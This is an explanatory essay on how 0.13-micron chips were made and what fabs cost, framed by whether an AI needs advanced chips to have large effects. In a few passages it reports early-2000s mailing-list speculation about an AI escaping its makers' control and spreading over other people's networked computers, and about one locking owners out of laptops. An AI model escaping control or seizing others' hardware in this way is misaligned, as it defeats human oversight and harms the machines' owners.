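# Sub-micron chip fabrication and whether an AI needs advanced chips to matter

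## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence runs on computer chips, and the most advanced chips come from a handful of very expensive factories. In 2001 the most advanced chips were the generation called "0.13 micron" (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). People who expected machine intelligence were already arguing over whether it would need such chips, better ones, or only better programs. The central question is whether an AI, or whoever builds one, must control advanced chip factories before it can have large effects.

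Commanding advanced chips need not mean owning them or the factory that makes them. Nvidia, whose processors dominate AI computing, designs its chips and pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. Most AI companies then buy or rent the chips. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, thinks this arrangement will not meet his needs. According to Sherwood News' *Musk's Terafab might be his most technically difficult challenge yet*, he put the world's yearly output of computing hardware at about 20 gigawatts, measured by the electricity it draws. He said his companies would need 50 times as much, so they had to build a factory themselves, although they had never fabricated a chip. His argument is about quantity, and it is no reason to think that an AI running on a smaller supply of bought chips would have small effects.

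A lot also hangs on what it would mean for an AI to "matter", because three meanings of the word tend to run together.

One way an AI can matter is by having large effects. A program that broke into most of the world's laptops and locked their owners out would do enormous damage without a factory having to make another chip.

Another is continuing to improve. The program that locked the laptops might never get better at anything. If producing a more capable successor took a hundred times as much computing, somebody would have to supply new chips, unless someone found a method that got the same result out of the same laptops.

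The last is surviving, or growing, without human industry. An AI could run every data centre on Earth and improve every month, yet still lose its machines one by one as parts failed and people stopped making replacements. A crude, older kind of chip might even be better than an advanced one for keeping the system going, if machines could make only the crude one without human help.

### Chips, factories and arithmetic

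A transistor is a switch made from a sliver of silicon. An electric field opens a channel in the silicon that lets current flow, as Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think* explains. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, which combines on-and-off signals by a fixed rule. A modern chip the size of a thumbnail holds billions of gates.

Manufacturers make many chips at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon 200 or 300 millimetres across. They print the circuit patterns on it, usually by shining light through a mask (lithography), then cut the wafer into separate chips. The factory is called a fab. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that a cutting-edge fab costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. A foundry is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, as TSMC does for Nvidia.

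Chips differ in how specialized they are. An ordinary processor can run any program, a few steps at a time. A GPU (graphics processing unit) was originally a chip for drawing images. It does thousands of simple calculations at once, which also suits neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) has a fixed circuit designed for one purpose. An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) has a circuit that its owner can reconfigure after manufacture by loading a file.

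Engineers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. A job of 10^18 FLOP takes a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, on a machine that sustains 10^12 FLOP/s. On a machine a thousand times slower, it takes more than thirty years. A slow chip can therefore still do most computations in principle, but it often finishes too late for the results to be useful.

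Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of data. Inference is running the finished model. Training a large model takes far more arithmetic than answering any one question with it, so a machine that could never have trained the model may still be able to run it.

### What "0.13 micron" measures

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named after a length. The 0.13 micron node is also called the 130 nanometre (nm) node, because the two lengths are equal. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.

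The length used to correspond to real dimensions on the chip. Samuel Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020) traces it to two of them, gate length and half-pitch. Gate length is roughly the distance that current crosses inside a transistor, and half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one metal wire to the start of the next. Through the 1970s and 1980s the two were about equal, and chipmakers cut both by about 30 per cent with each generation. Each cut reduced a transistor's area by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fit on the same silicon.

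Gate length and wire spacing began to shrink at different rates in the mid-1990s. IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law* describes how chipmakers began etching away the ends of the gates after printing them, because a shorter gate switches faster. The 0.13-micron process that Intel (2000) announced had 70 nm gates, but its wires had not shrunk to match. WikiChip's *130 nm lithography process* gives 319 nm from one Intel gate to the next and 345 nm from wire to wire. Neither the gate length nor half of either spacing equals 130 nm. According to IEEE Spectrum, Intel used the 0.13-micron name because it was the next one in the series.

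On newer chips, by contrast, most of the important features are larger than the name suggests. In the industry roadmap that Samuel Moore cites, the "5 nm" node has gates 48 nm apart and wires 36 nm apart. He also reports a rough way to compare generations, which is to multiply the two spacings to get the least area a transistor can occupy. That area is about 110,000 square nanometres for Intel's 0.13-micron process and about 1,700 for the 5 nm node, so density improved some 64 times. The names imply an improvement of (130 ÷ 5)², or 676 times, which is about ten times too much. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* also warns that "2 nm" from three manufacturers can mean three different sets of dimensions.

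The 0.13-micron process is a useful reference point because of when it arrived. It entered volume production in 2001 as the leading edge, and the next full node, 90 nm, replaced it in 2004. Intel expected it to yield processors with more than 100 million transistors. Chipmaking at this level was already expensive. IBM planned to spend $2.5 billion on one fab in East Fishkill, New York, according to an April 2001 news item from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. Many companies still had their own 0.13-micron processes, however. WikiChip lists Intel, TSMC, Samsung, Fujitsu, Motorola, AMD, NEC, Texas Instruments and a partnership of IBM, Infineon and UMC. By 2020, Samuel Moore counted three companies still pursuing the most advanced logic chips.

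### What people expected AI to run on

The 0.13-micron generation arrived during a long dispute on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who expected technology to transform human life. Eugene Leitl, one of the list's busiest contributors on hardware, named two bottlenecks in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (2000): getting hardware with enough speed and memory, and finding a way to program it to act intelligently.

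Leitl (1999), in *COMP: AI substrate*, had already sketched an answer to the hardware half of the question using off-the-shelf parts. He started from a digital signal processor, a cheap chip for handling sound, radio and similar signals. Analog Devices was about to sell one with a peak speed of 600 million FLOP/s for $10 in bulk. Leitl proposed linking about 4,000 of them in a three-dimensional lattice. The machine would peak at 2.5 trillion FLOP/s, draw 17 kilowatts and fit into a twentieth of a cubic metre. It would use about $50,000 worth of silicon, so a million dollars would buy enough for twenty machines.

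The arithmetic behind the hardware half of the plan was sound, although peak speeds overstate any machine's performance, and this half required no new fab. The software half was speculative. Leitl wondered what the lattice could do "if properly programmed", but did not claim that it would think. He doubted that people could program it, so he wanted the machine to evolve its own code by shuffling instructions around the clock. Random changes nearly always break a program, so the machine would first have to evolve a method of mutation that broke programs less often. The post reports no trial of the idea.

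In *CHIPS that do it*, Robert Bradbury (2000) predicted that a desktop machine would have close to the capacity of a human brain by 2010, which would leave ten years to work out how to program it. He started from the FUZION 150, a new parallel chip that its makers said could do 1.5 trillion operations per second. He called the 0.25-micron chip obsolete before release, since 0.18 micron was current and IBM was due to reach 0.13 the following year. About 700 of the chips would reach 10^15 operations per second, which he took to be the middle of the estimates for a human brain, and would use some 20,000 watts. He assumed that both the number of chips and the power needed would fall by a factor of ten in ten years.

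Even a tenfold improvement would leave 70 chips drawing two kilowatts, which is a lot for a desktop machine. The estimate of the brain's computing speed is a weaker point. Hans Moravec's *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995) estimates that the retina's job would take a billion computations per second, and multiplies that by ten thousand to get 10^13 for the whole brain. Bradbury's *Human brain equivalence on a chip by 2005?* gave 10^17 as the conservative figure, so the estimates differed by a factor of ten thousand. The comparison also depended heavily on which operations were counted. The FUZION's 1.5 trillion operations per second were on whole numbers, and its floating-point speed was 500 times lower, at 3 billion FLOP/s. In the later piece, Bradbury also wrote a planned speed of 400 billion operations per second as 4×10^14 instead of 4×10^11, which made a chip promised for 2002 seem a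 thousand times closer to the brain than it was. The chip came from a German start-up called Pact, and the analysts quoted by Clarke (2000) in *Beefy parallel processor packs 128 cores* worried less about its speed than about whether anyone could program it.

Not everyone on the list thought speed was the issue. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Rogers (2001) defended his view that AI could run on just about any reasonable piece of silicon, and wrote that it would still be AI on hardware too slow to make it useful. Leitl replied in the same thread (6 May 2001) that an AI which took a million years to say hello would not be very recognisable as one. Rogers was making an abstract point about what intelligence is, since the same program gives the same answers on a slow machine. Leitl's objection is the one that matters for whether an AI can have large effects, because an AI that is too slow cannot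 respond to events in time.

The argument became more practical in September, when Charles Hixson, another contributor, priced a cluster of 25 ordinary processors at about $25,000 and imagined extending it to 125. He felt fairly certain that hardware would not be the problem once the software was ready. Leitl (2001), in *Re: Hawking on AI dominance*, answered that AI was impossible on current hardware because it was too slow. He wrote that clusters of ordinary computers worked up to several thousand machines, after which floor space, power, cooling and breakdowns made them impractical, and that the processors would sit idle waiting for data from memory. He granted that off-the-shelf parts were the best buy and might remain so for another decade, but he expected special-purpose hardware early in the 2000s. He was partly right. AI did move to specialised chips, but later than he expected, mostly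 in the 2010s, and by way of GPUs that people had bought for gaming.

Leitl was pessimistic about current machines but feared later ones. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Leitl (1 May 2001) argued that hardware was improving much faster than human programmers could learn to use it, so a growing share of the world's computing power was being wasted. Anyone who found an automatic way to use that power properly and released the result onto the network might very soon lose control of it. In that scenario, the AI would have its large effects while running on chips that other people had made and paid for. Anders Sandberg, also on the list, objected that this argument tacitly assumed software would improve in one sudden jump. If it improved gradually, people would put the spare computing power to use along the way. In his reply to Sandberg, Leitl (1 May 2001) admitted the assumption and defended it from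 the field's past record, but conceded that there were few data on how large the gap between hardware and software really was. Four weeks later, in *AIs on the Internut*, Leitl (2001) judged that the machines then online had too few transistors, and links too slow, to look dangerous, though he thought this might change in several decades.

Leitl (2001), in *Re: How to help create a singularity*, complained that running a new design through a fab cost so much that foundries could not afford to try outlandish ones and filled their production lines with chips that were sure to sell. An inventor with a strange idea for AI hardware therefore had nowhere to have it made. His solution was a desktop circuit printer cheap enough for hobbyists, which he expected in 15 to 20 years, between 2016 and 2021. Leading-edge fabs instead became more expensive, rising from $2.5 billion for IBM's plant to four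 to ten times as much.

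## How a 0.13-micron chip is made

A 0.13-micron processor has tens of millions of transistors in the surface of its silicon and several layers of metal wiring above them. The fab builds these layers from the bottom up, working on every chip on the wafer at once. Much of the work repeats a cycle of laying down a film, printing a pattern over it, and etching away whatever the pattern leaves bare. According to the Intel Technology Journal's *Semiconductor Technology and Manufacturing* (2002), chips of this period had about 25 patterned layers, each needing its own mask. Intel's 0.13-micron process took several hundred steps on 50 to 100 different kinds of machine.

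### From bare silicon to transistors

The fab starts with a bare wafer, a polished slice of a single crystal of very pure silicon. Crystal faults or traces of metal already in the wafer can spoil the transistors built on it. Most companies began 0.13-micron production on 200 mm wafers. Intel moved to 300 mm wafers within the same generation and announced its first working chips on them in April 2001. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer but room for about 2.4 times as many chips, because rectangular chips waste a smaller share of a larger circle at its edge. A full batch of the larger wafers weighed 18 pounds instead of 8, so Intel used machines on tracks to move batches between tools rather than having people carry them.

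Neighbouring transistors must not leak current into each other, so the fab first cuts trenches between them. A machine spreads a light-sensitive film, called resist, over the wafer. Another shines ultraviolet light onto the resist through a mask, and a chemical developer washes away the parts the light altered. An electrically charged gas then eats into the bare silicon. Intel's trenches were 450 nm deep. The fab fills them with silicon dioxide, which is essentially glass and does not conduct, and polishes the surface flat, leaving islands of silicon separated by glass. A dust particle that blocks the light can leave a trench uncut, and a bubble in the glass can weaken the barrier.

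Silicon is useful for transistors only once it contains a small number of foreign atoms, called dopants. Phosphorus and arsenic add spare electrons, while boron leaves the silicon short of them. Logic chips pair two opposite kinds of transistor, so the fab has to prepare regions of both types. An implanter fires a beam of dopants into the wafer, while resist shields the areas that should not receive them. The beam's energy sets their depth. Intel put the heaviest doping below the surface because heavy doping throughout the region, though simpler, would have reduced the current and made the switching voltage vary more from one transistor to the next.

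The next layer, the gate oxide, is the thinnest. In a hot furnace, oxygen turns the surface of the silicon into silicon dioxide. Intel's gate oxide was 1.5 nm thick, only a few atoms. The gate will sit on this oxide and control the current underneath, and its control improves as the oxide gets thinner. But electrons can tunnel through a barrier this thin. *Semiconductor Manufacturing and Inspection Technologies for the 0.1 µm Process Generation* (Tokunaga, Kimura and colleagues, 2000) puts the limit at 1.5 nm for fast chips and 2 nm for low-power ones, because thinner silicon dioxide leaks more than the industry's targets allowed. Intel's oxide was already at the limit for fast chips, so going thinner meant either accepting more leakage or finding a different insulator.

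To make the gates, the fab covers the wafer with 160 nm of polysilicon (silicon made up of many small crystals), prints the gate pattern, and etches away the rest. The etch has to cut through the polysilicon and stop on an oxide about a hundredth as thick. Intel's gates were 70 nm long when it announced the process in 2000 and 60 nm by 2002. Its engineers wanted a Pentium 4 processor that ran above 3 GHz, and their circuit simulations showed that this required 60 nm gates on 1.5 nm of oxide. Tokunaga and colleagues give 10 per cent as the largest error allowed in gate length, or 6 nm on a 60 nm gate. A transistor is slow if its gate is too long and never quite turns off if its gate is too short.

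The gate now also serves as a stencil. When the implanter fires dopants at the wafer again, the gate shields the silicon under it, and the dopants land on either side, forming the source and the drain. Current flows between these two regions when the transistor is on. Intel used several implants: shallow ones close to the gate, deeper ones further out, and steeply tilted ones that kept the source and drain from interfering with each other beneath the gate. The gate's walls must be vertical, because a sloping wall lets dopants into the wrong place. A short burst of heat then repairs the damaged crystal and locks the dopants into it. Too much heat spreads the dopants and brings the source and drain too close together.

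Finally, the fab coats the exposed silicon with cobalt, which reacts with the silicon to form a good conductor, and the transistor is complete. Intel offered its designers two versions. The faster version of the electron-carrying transistor passed 14 per cent more current when on but leaked ten times as much when off, so it made sense to use that version sparingly, on the paths that limited the whole chip's speed.

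### Printing lines narrower than the wavelength of light

Whether a fab can make a given generation of chip at all depends mostly on lithography. Light spreads as it passes through a small opening, so the image on the wafer is always a little blurred. Engineers estimate the finest pattern a machine can print with a short formula:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses. The "feature" is the half-pitch of a dense row of lines. k1 covers everything else: the mask design, the angle of the light, the resist quality, and how tightly the fab controls them all. With a lower k1, the same machine can print finer lines.

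The lithography machines in general use around 2000 used deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 248 nm. Tokunaga and colleagues give a k1 of 0.50 for ordinary printing. With an NA of 0.7, the smallest half-pitch is 0.50 × 248 / 0.7, or 177 nm, which is too large. To print 130 nm, k1 has to fall to 130 × 0.7 / 248, or about 0.37. Tokunaga and colleagues put k1 at 0.35 with special techniques to sharpen the image, so printing 130 nm was just possible.

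A larger lens also gives finer lines, but the depth over which the image stays sharp shrinks with the square of the NA, so a slightly uneven wafer drifts out of focus. Switching to a shorter wavelength looked safer, and Diefendorff (1998) reported in *The Race to Point One Eight* that machines with 193 nm light "must be in place" for 0.13 micron. Calculation supports this, because at an NA of 0.7 and a k1 of 0.50, 193 nm light prints 138 nm lines, which would have needed hardly any sharpening to reach 0.13 micron.

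Intel nevertheless printed the finest layers of its 0.13-micron chips with 248 nm light. According to the Intel Technology Journal, the newer 193 nm machines were late. Prototypes had existed since 1996, but suppliers delivered the first production models only in 2001 and in small numbers, partly because no mature resist existed for the new wavelength. The journal forecast that the industry would begin volume production with 193 nm light in the second half of 2002, more than a year after the first 0.13-micron chips.

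A phase-shift mask is one way to print finer features with the same light. When two openings in a mask lie close together, the light from each spreads and overlaps in the gap between them, which should stay dark. On an ordinary mask, the overlapping light adds up and exposes the gap. On a phase-shift mask, the glass at one opening is thinner, so the light there comes out half a wavelength out of step with the light from the other. In the gap, the peaks of one beam meet the troughs of the other and cancel them, leaving a sharp dark line. TSMC had its own phase-shift process by April 2000, according to its head of research, Shang-yi Chiang, in *TSMC weighs pain versus gain in 130-nm technology* (Lammers, 2000).

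Corrected mask shapes deal with another kind of blur. The ends of lines print too short, corners come out round, and a line with close neighbours prints at a different width from the same line standing alone. These distortions are predictable, so software calculates them in advance and alters the mask to offset them, with longer line ends, small extra blocks at the corners and adjusted widths. This method is called optical proximity correction. Tokunaga and colleagues wanted the software to allow for etching as well, because etching can also change a line's width depending on how crowded the pattern is. These techniques let manufacturers make another generation of chips with a wavelength they already used, through more calculation and more elaborate masks.

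Only a few layers needed the sharpest printing. Intel counted four to six "critical" layers, which set the size of the transistors. It printed the looser wiring layers on machines left over from earlier generations.

Intel's densest lines also had a half-pitch somewhat above 130 nm. In Intel's table of dimensions, wires in the lowest metal layer have a pitch of 293 nm, or a half-pitch of 147 nm, which requires a k1 of 0.41 at the same NA. (WikiChip lists the wire pitch as 345 nm, but in Intel's table that is the pitch of the isolation trenches. The text beside the table gives 350 nm for the wires. Using the table's 293 nm, density has improved about 54 times between Intel's 0.13-micron process and the 5 nm node, not 64.) In the industry's 2001 roadmap, reproduced in Kahng (2002), 130 nm is the half-pitch of memory chips, and processors have a half-pitch of 150 nm.

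Gates could be much narrower than the half-pitch because they are spaced well apart and the fab can trim a line after printing it. The same roadmap lists gates on low-power chips as printed at 130 nm and trimmed to 90 nm. The formula limits how thin a single line can be much less than it limits how closely lines can be packed.

Each new pattern must also line up with the ones beneath it. A slightly misplaced contact hole can miss its transistor or touch a neighboring one. ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, sold TSMC a model with two wafer stages, which can measure one wafer while exposing another. The extra measurement helps the machine align patterns and control line widths without slowing production.

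### Copper wires and fragile insulators

The transistors still have to be connected. The fab covers them with an insulator, etches a hole down to each point that needs a connection, and fills the holes with tungsten. If the etch goes too deep at the edge of a transistor, it can break through the isolation trench and short the circuit to the silicon below. Intel guarded against this by putting a thin layer of silicon nitride under the insulator. The etch removes the nitride much more slowly than the insulator, so the nitride acts as a stop.

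Earlier chips mostly had aluminium wires above this level. Gwennap explains in *IC Makers Confront RC Limitations* why they had become a problem. A signal takes longer to travel along a wire with higher resistance or higher capacitance, which is the amount of charge needed to change the wire's voltage. A wire half as wide and one and a half times as thick has a third more resistance for the same length. Making the wire even thicker lowers its resistance but raises its capacitance, because the tall sides of neighbouring wires face each other. Transistors were getting faster with every generation while the wires were getting slower. Diefendorff warned in 1998 that 0.13-micron circuits might be slower than their predecessors unless the industry changed its materials.

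Copper has a lower resistance than aluminium, but its atoms spread easily through silicon and ruin transistors. Chipmakers therefore have to wrap every copper wire in a barrier, and keep the machines that handle copper away from bare silicon. Gwennap describes the method that IBM introduced, called dual damascene after the craft of inlaying metal:

1. The fab lays down an insulator and etches it twice, once for the trenches that will hold the wires and once for the vertical holes that connect them to the layer below.
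2. It lines the trenches and holes with a thin conducting barrier.
3. It fills them with copper and polishes off everything above the surface.
4. It seals the top with a second, non-conducting barrier.

Intel used this method on the upper five of its six copper layers and a simpler version, with only trenches, on the lowest. The wires in the top layer were 1,143 nm apart and 1,200 nm thick, much coarser than those in the bottom layer. Electronic Design reported that IBM's rival process had up to nine layers of copper.

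Polishing is the delicate part because stopping too soon leaves a film of copper that joins wires that should be separate, while going on too long thins the wires and raises their resistance. Tokunaga and colleagues describe an abrasive-free polishing fluid, which Hitachi helped develop, that removed little of the wires or insulator even when the fab polished longer than necessary. They also worried about tiny empty pockets inside the copper, which could make a wire fail once the chip was in use.

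Chipmakers changed the insulator to cut capacitance. A material's dielectric constant, k, measures how much it raises the capacitance of the wires embedded in it (this k is unrelated to k1). It is 1 for air and about 4 for silicon dioxide. Intel added fluorine to its silicon dioxide, which lowered k to 3.6. By Gwennap's figures, copper with its barrier has about 61 per cent of the resistance of aluminium with its lining. Multiplying that by the remaining 90 per cent of the capacitance gives 55 per cent of the old delay. Intel measured a reduction of about half.

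TSMC chose the fluorine mixture for its standard 0.13-micron process too. Chiang told Lammers that fluorine atoms tended to break loose and corrode the copper until his team found a way to contain them in late 1999. TSMC also wanted a faster process, using an insulator with a lower k, for customers such as makers of graphics and network chips. By April 2000 it had tried about 50 materials, some of which peeled off while others cracked.

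TSMC had narrowed the choice to two kinds of material from three suppliers. One was a carbon-doped oxide deposited from a gas, which fitted TSMC's existing equipment better but could not reach as low a k. The other was a liquid that spreads over a spinning wafer and hardens. It promised a lower k but was more likely to come loose or break. Either material had to stick to the layers above and below it and survive both the pressure of polishing after every layer of copper and the packaging that followed. TSMC meant to decide by June. In the same month, Diefendorff (2000) reported in *TSMC Sets Sights on #1* that TSMC had already given customers its 0.13-micron design rules, which set the minimum widths and spacings in a chip design.

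The fast process was due in mid-2001. In April 2003 TSMC (2003) announced that it was the first foundry to put a low-k 0.13-micron process into volume production. One customer, Agere Systems, reported chips that were 20 per cent faster and used 20 per cent less power than competing chips without the new insulator. These are the customer's own figures, published in a TSMC press release, but a gain of that size would explain why TSMC kept trying after so many materials had failed. The ordinary process had not had to wait for the new insulator, and by then TSMC had shipped more than 100,000 wafers across all its versions of 0.13 micron.

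### Testing, cutting and packaging

When the last layer is finished, a tester presses fine metal needles onto each chip's contacts, runs signals through it, and records whether it fails. Working chips differ from one another, and Intel sorted its Pentium 4s by the highest clock speed they could reach. It also compared this speed with the current they drew when idle.

A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips. Machines fix the good ones into packages, and Intel uses tiny solder bumps for this. The package delivers power, carries signals in and out, and removes heat. A good chip can still fail during packaging. It can crack, static electricity can burn through a gate oxide, and a weak insulator can tear when the package heats up and pulls on it. For the low-k process, the packaging companies ASE and Amkor had to work with TSMC to make sure their packages did not damage the chips. A final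 test follows packaging.

### Why most of the difficulty is in the yield

A useful process has to repeat all the steps above on millions of chips, and small failure rates at each step compound quickly. Suppose a process has 500 steps and each one leaves 99.9 per cent of the chips undamaged. The share that survives them all is 0.999^500, or about 61 per cent. If each step is 99.99 per cent reliable, the share rises to about 95 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, fewer than one chip in a hundred would work.

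That calculation ignores the size of the chip, which matters because a larger chip is a larger target for dust. The simplest model assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random:

Y = exp(−area × defect density)

The yield, or the fraction of chips that work, can be estimated as exp(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the density of fatal defects. With an illustrative density of 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a chip of half a square centimetre has a yield of 78 per cent, and a chip of four square centimetres has a yield of about 14 per cent. Ignoring waste at the edge, a 200 mm wafer, with an area of 314 square centimetres, holds about 628 of the small chips or 78 of the large ones. About 489 of the small chips would work, compared with 10 or 11 of the large ones. The wafer therefore produces about 46 times as many working small chips as large ones, although the large chip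 is only eight times the size.

The two calculations are equivalent. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a chip of one square centimetre has a yield of exp(−0.5), which is again 61 per cent. If the defects come equally from 500 steps, each step adds 0.001 per square centimetre, or about one fatal defect for every three wafers. Over all 500 steps, that rate is enough to lose 39 per cent of the chips.

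The model underestimates how many large chips will work, because real defects often cluster. If a scratch causes five defects on the same chip, only that chip is lost. Designers can also add spare rows of memory cells to replace faulty ones. Actual defect densities are hard to find because they reveal a company's costs. Intel, for example, published a graph of its progress with no units on the axis.

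Many kinds of fault can ruin a chip. A cross-section drawn by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) shows particles, cracks, breaks in wires, shorts between wires, layers of the wrong thickness, misaligned patterns, contamination and damage from static electricity. As features shrink, a particle too small to bridge two wires in one generation of chips may be large enough in the next. Diefendorff noted that each reduction in feature size therefore required cleaner fabs and purer chemicals.

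Finding the cause of a fault is slow because wafers take so long to get through the fab. A common rule of thumb is one to two days per patterned layer, including time spent queueing for machines, so 25 layers take roughly four to seven weeks. If something goes wrong in the isolation trenches and nobody notices until the final electrical test, the fab may have a month's worth of bad wafers behind the first one. Chipmakers therefore measure wafers along the way. Tokunaga and colleagues recommend inspection with electron microscopes that compare neighbouring chips, since a mark that appears on only one is probably a defect.

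Memory chips also help engineers find defects in a new process. Intel spent about a year running an 18-megabit memory chip through its new process before it announced that development was complete. The chip repeats a six-transistor cell about 18 million times, so it contains more than 100 million transistors, and engineers can locate a defect by checking which cell failed.

Intel's history shows how little of this knowledge is in the written recipe. Intel developed its 1-micron process at one fab and transferred it to three others. The first copied the original closely. Engineers at the second and third made changes they thought were improvements, and the number of good chips per wafer fell by as much as a factor of ten. Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly, under which every fab uses the same machines, chemicals, settings and even building connections unless that is impossible.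 At 0.13 micron, five fabs started up with matching yields.

The steps are hard to change separately because they affect each other. For example, the furnace heat that grows an oxide also moves the dopants already in the silicon. When Intel switched to 300 mm wafers, it had to replace the machines and rewrite every recipe, so it could not copy the old process exactly. Instead, it matched the old process's film thicknesses, electrical behaviour and, eventually, yield. The 300 mm line began with a lower yield but had caught up by the time volume production started. At every stage, Intel had a working 200 mm process to compare against. An organisation with only the published description, whether run by people or machines, would have no such reference, and the experience of Intel's second and third fabs suggests that it would get far fewer working chips at first.

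### What later generations added

In 2002 Intel planned to keep shortening the wavelength, using 193 nm light for the 90 nm node, 157 nm for the 65 nm node, and extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV) at about 13 nm for the 45 nm node, due in 2007. The change to 193 nm happened, but the next two did not go to plan. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *ArF immersion scanner*, lenses, masks and resists for 157 nm were all difficult to develop, and the industry soon turned to another idea.

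Immersion lithography puts water between the lens and the wafer. The numerical aperture (NA) equals n × sin θ, where θ is half the angle of the cone of light and n is the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer. Air has an n of 1, which limits the NA to 1. Water has a higher n, so it raises that limit. TSMC and Nikon both proposed the method in 2002. ASML delivered a prototype in 2003 and a machine with an NA of 1.35 in 2007.

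For a dense row of lines printed in a single exposure, k1 in the resolution formula has a physical minimum of 0.25, whatever mask is used.

| Light and lens | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.50 | At k1 = 0.35 | At k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 248 nm, NA 0.7 | 177 nm | 124 nm | 89 nm |
| 193 nm, NA 0.7 | 138 nm | 97 nm | 69 nm |
| 193 nm in water, NA 1.35 | 71 nm | 50 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV, 13.5 nm, NA 0.33 | 20 nm | 14 nm | 10 nm |

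Manufacturers turned to multiple patterning to print lines closer together than immersion alone could. They split a dense layer between two or more masks, print every other line with the first, and fill in the gaps with the next. This works with existing machines, but it adds masks and steps, each of which takes time and can go wrong. The patterns must also line up to within a small fraction of a line's width.

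The wires of the 5 nm node are 36 nm apart, a half-pitch of 18 nm. Printing them in one exposure with immersion would require a k1 of 0.13, about half the physical minimum. With EUV it takes 0.44, which is easier to achieve than the 0.37 needed to print a 130 nm half-pitch with 248 nm light. EUV is difficult because air and glass both absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus with mirrors. EUV entered volume production only around 2019, more than a decade after the date on Intel's roadmap.

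Manufacturers then used EUV on more and more layers. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Places Massive EUV Tools Order to Boost Capacity*, TSMC's first process to use EUV, an improved 7 nm one, had up to four EUV layers, rising to as many as 14 at the 5 nm node and more than 20 at 3 nm. The depth of focus is so shallow that the wafer's flatness has become critical. Even slight bumps can blur the pattern and misalign the next layer, according to Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools*.

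Intel (2002) also changed the transistor at the 90 nm node by introducing strained silicon, a crystal slightly stretched or squeezed so that current flows through it more easily. At 45 nm, Intel replaced the silicon dioxide under the gate with a hafnium compound. The new layer could be thicker, so fewer electrons tunnelled through it, without weakening the gate's control over the channel.

Shorter gates eventually lost that control anyway, because a gate lying flat on the silicon has little influence on current flowing deeper down. At 22 nm, Intel made the channel a thin upright fin and wrapped the gate over three sides. The newest processes stack several thin sheets of silicon and surround each one with the gate. To make them, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium, and fills the narrow gaps with insulator and metal. A 0.13-micron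 fab has no equivalent of that sequence because its gates lie on a flat surface.

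## What it takes to own such a factory, or to use someone else's

When the 0.13-micron process was new, IBM planned to spend $2.5 billion on a plant at East Fishkill. Buyers willing to use old equipment can now pay far less. In 2025 SkyWater, an American foundry, bought a running 200 mm fab in Austin, Texas, from the German chipmaker Infineon for roughly $100 million. The fab could run 0.13-micron processes, and the deal included its workforce and a multi-year order to make chips for Infineon. A buyer who can't get a used fab has to build most of what IBM planned to build at East Fishkill.

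### What the money buys

Much of the building is clean room. Fans push filtered air down from the ceiling and out through the floor to carry dust away from the wafers, and people work in suits that cover nearly everything but their eyes. Intel's first 0.13-micron fab for 300 mm wafers, in Oregon, had 135,000 square feet of clean room, or about 12,500 square metres. Diefendorff gives 190,000 square feet for TSMC's Fab 6, then the largest in the world. Specialist plants can be far smaller. Mapper, a Moscow company that makes silicon sensors on 100 mm wafers, has 1,500 square metres, some 30 machines and about 70 specialists, according to CNews' *Раскрыт покупатель первого российского серийного литографа. Поставка до конца 2026 года* (2026). It can process up to 5,000 wafers a year. TSMC planned to process 602,000 wafers in Fab 6 in 2001, each with four times the area of Mapper's.

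The fab also needs a constant flow of supplies. It rinses wafers repeatedly in water so pure that it barely conducts electricity, and a large fab uses millions of litres a day. Nitrogen keeps air away from the wafers. Silane, which supplies silicon for the films, can catch fire on contact with air, and arsine and phosphine, which supply dopants, are lethal. The lasers in the lithography machines consume mixtures of neon, fluorine and either krypton or argon. Resist spoils in storage, so a fab can't stockpile ten years' worth. The fab draws tens of megawatts of electricity, and a brief dip in voltage can ruin wafers in many machines at once. Intel expected the move to 300 mm wafers to cut energy and water use per chip by 40 per cent.

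Lithography machines account for only part of a factory's cost. According to CNews, a new Russian model processes 200 mm wafers at a rate of 43 an hour. With 25 layers to print on each wafer and no stoppages, one machine could finish about 41 wafers a day, or 15,000 a year. Matching Fab 6's planned output would take 40 machines. Tom's Hardware's *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool* estimates a price of $7.3 million for a Russian model that prints finer features. At that price, 40 machines would cost about $290 million, a little over a tenth of IBM's budget. The best machines of 2001 cost more, so the true share was higher, but most of the money still went on the building and the dozens of other kinds of machine.

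A $2.5 billion fab has to run at high volume. Written off over five years, it costs $500 million a year. That is about $830 per wafer at 600,000 wafers a year, but about $33,000 at 15,000, not counting staff or chemicals. In 2000, Chiang of TSMC doubted that IBM could keep its technical lead, because it lacked the volume to sustain the investment.

Producing more chips also reduces defects. TSMC opened a new process to early production once the process had no more than 0.12 defects per square centimetre for each critical layer. Its mature processes had 0.015 to 0.03. With five critical layers, the random-defect formula gives a yield of 55 per cent at the start and 86 to 93 per cent at maturity for a one-square-centimetre chip.

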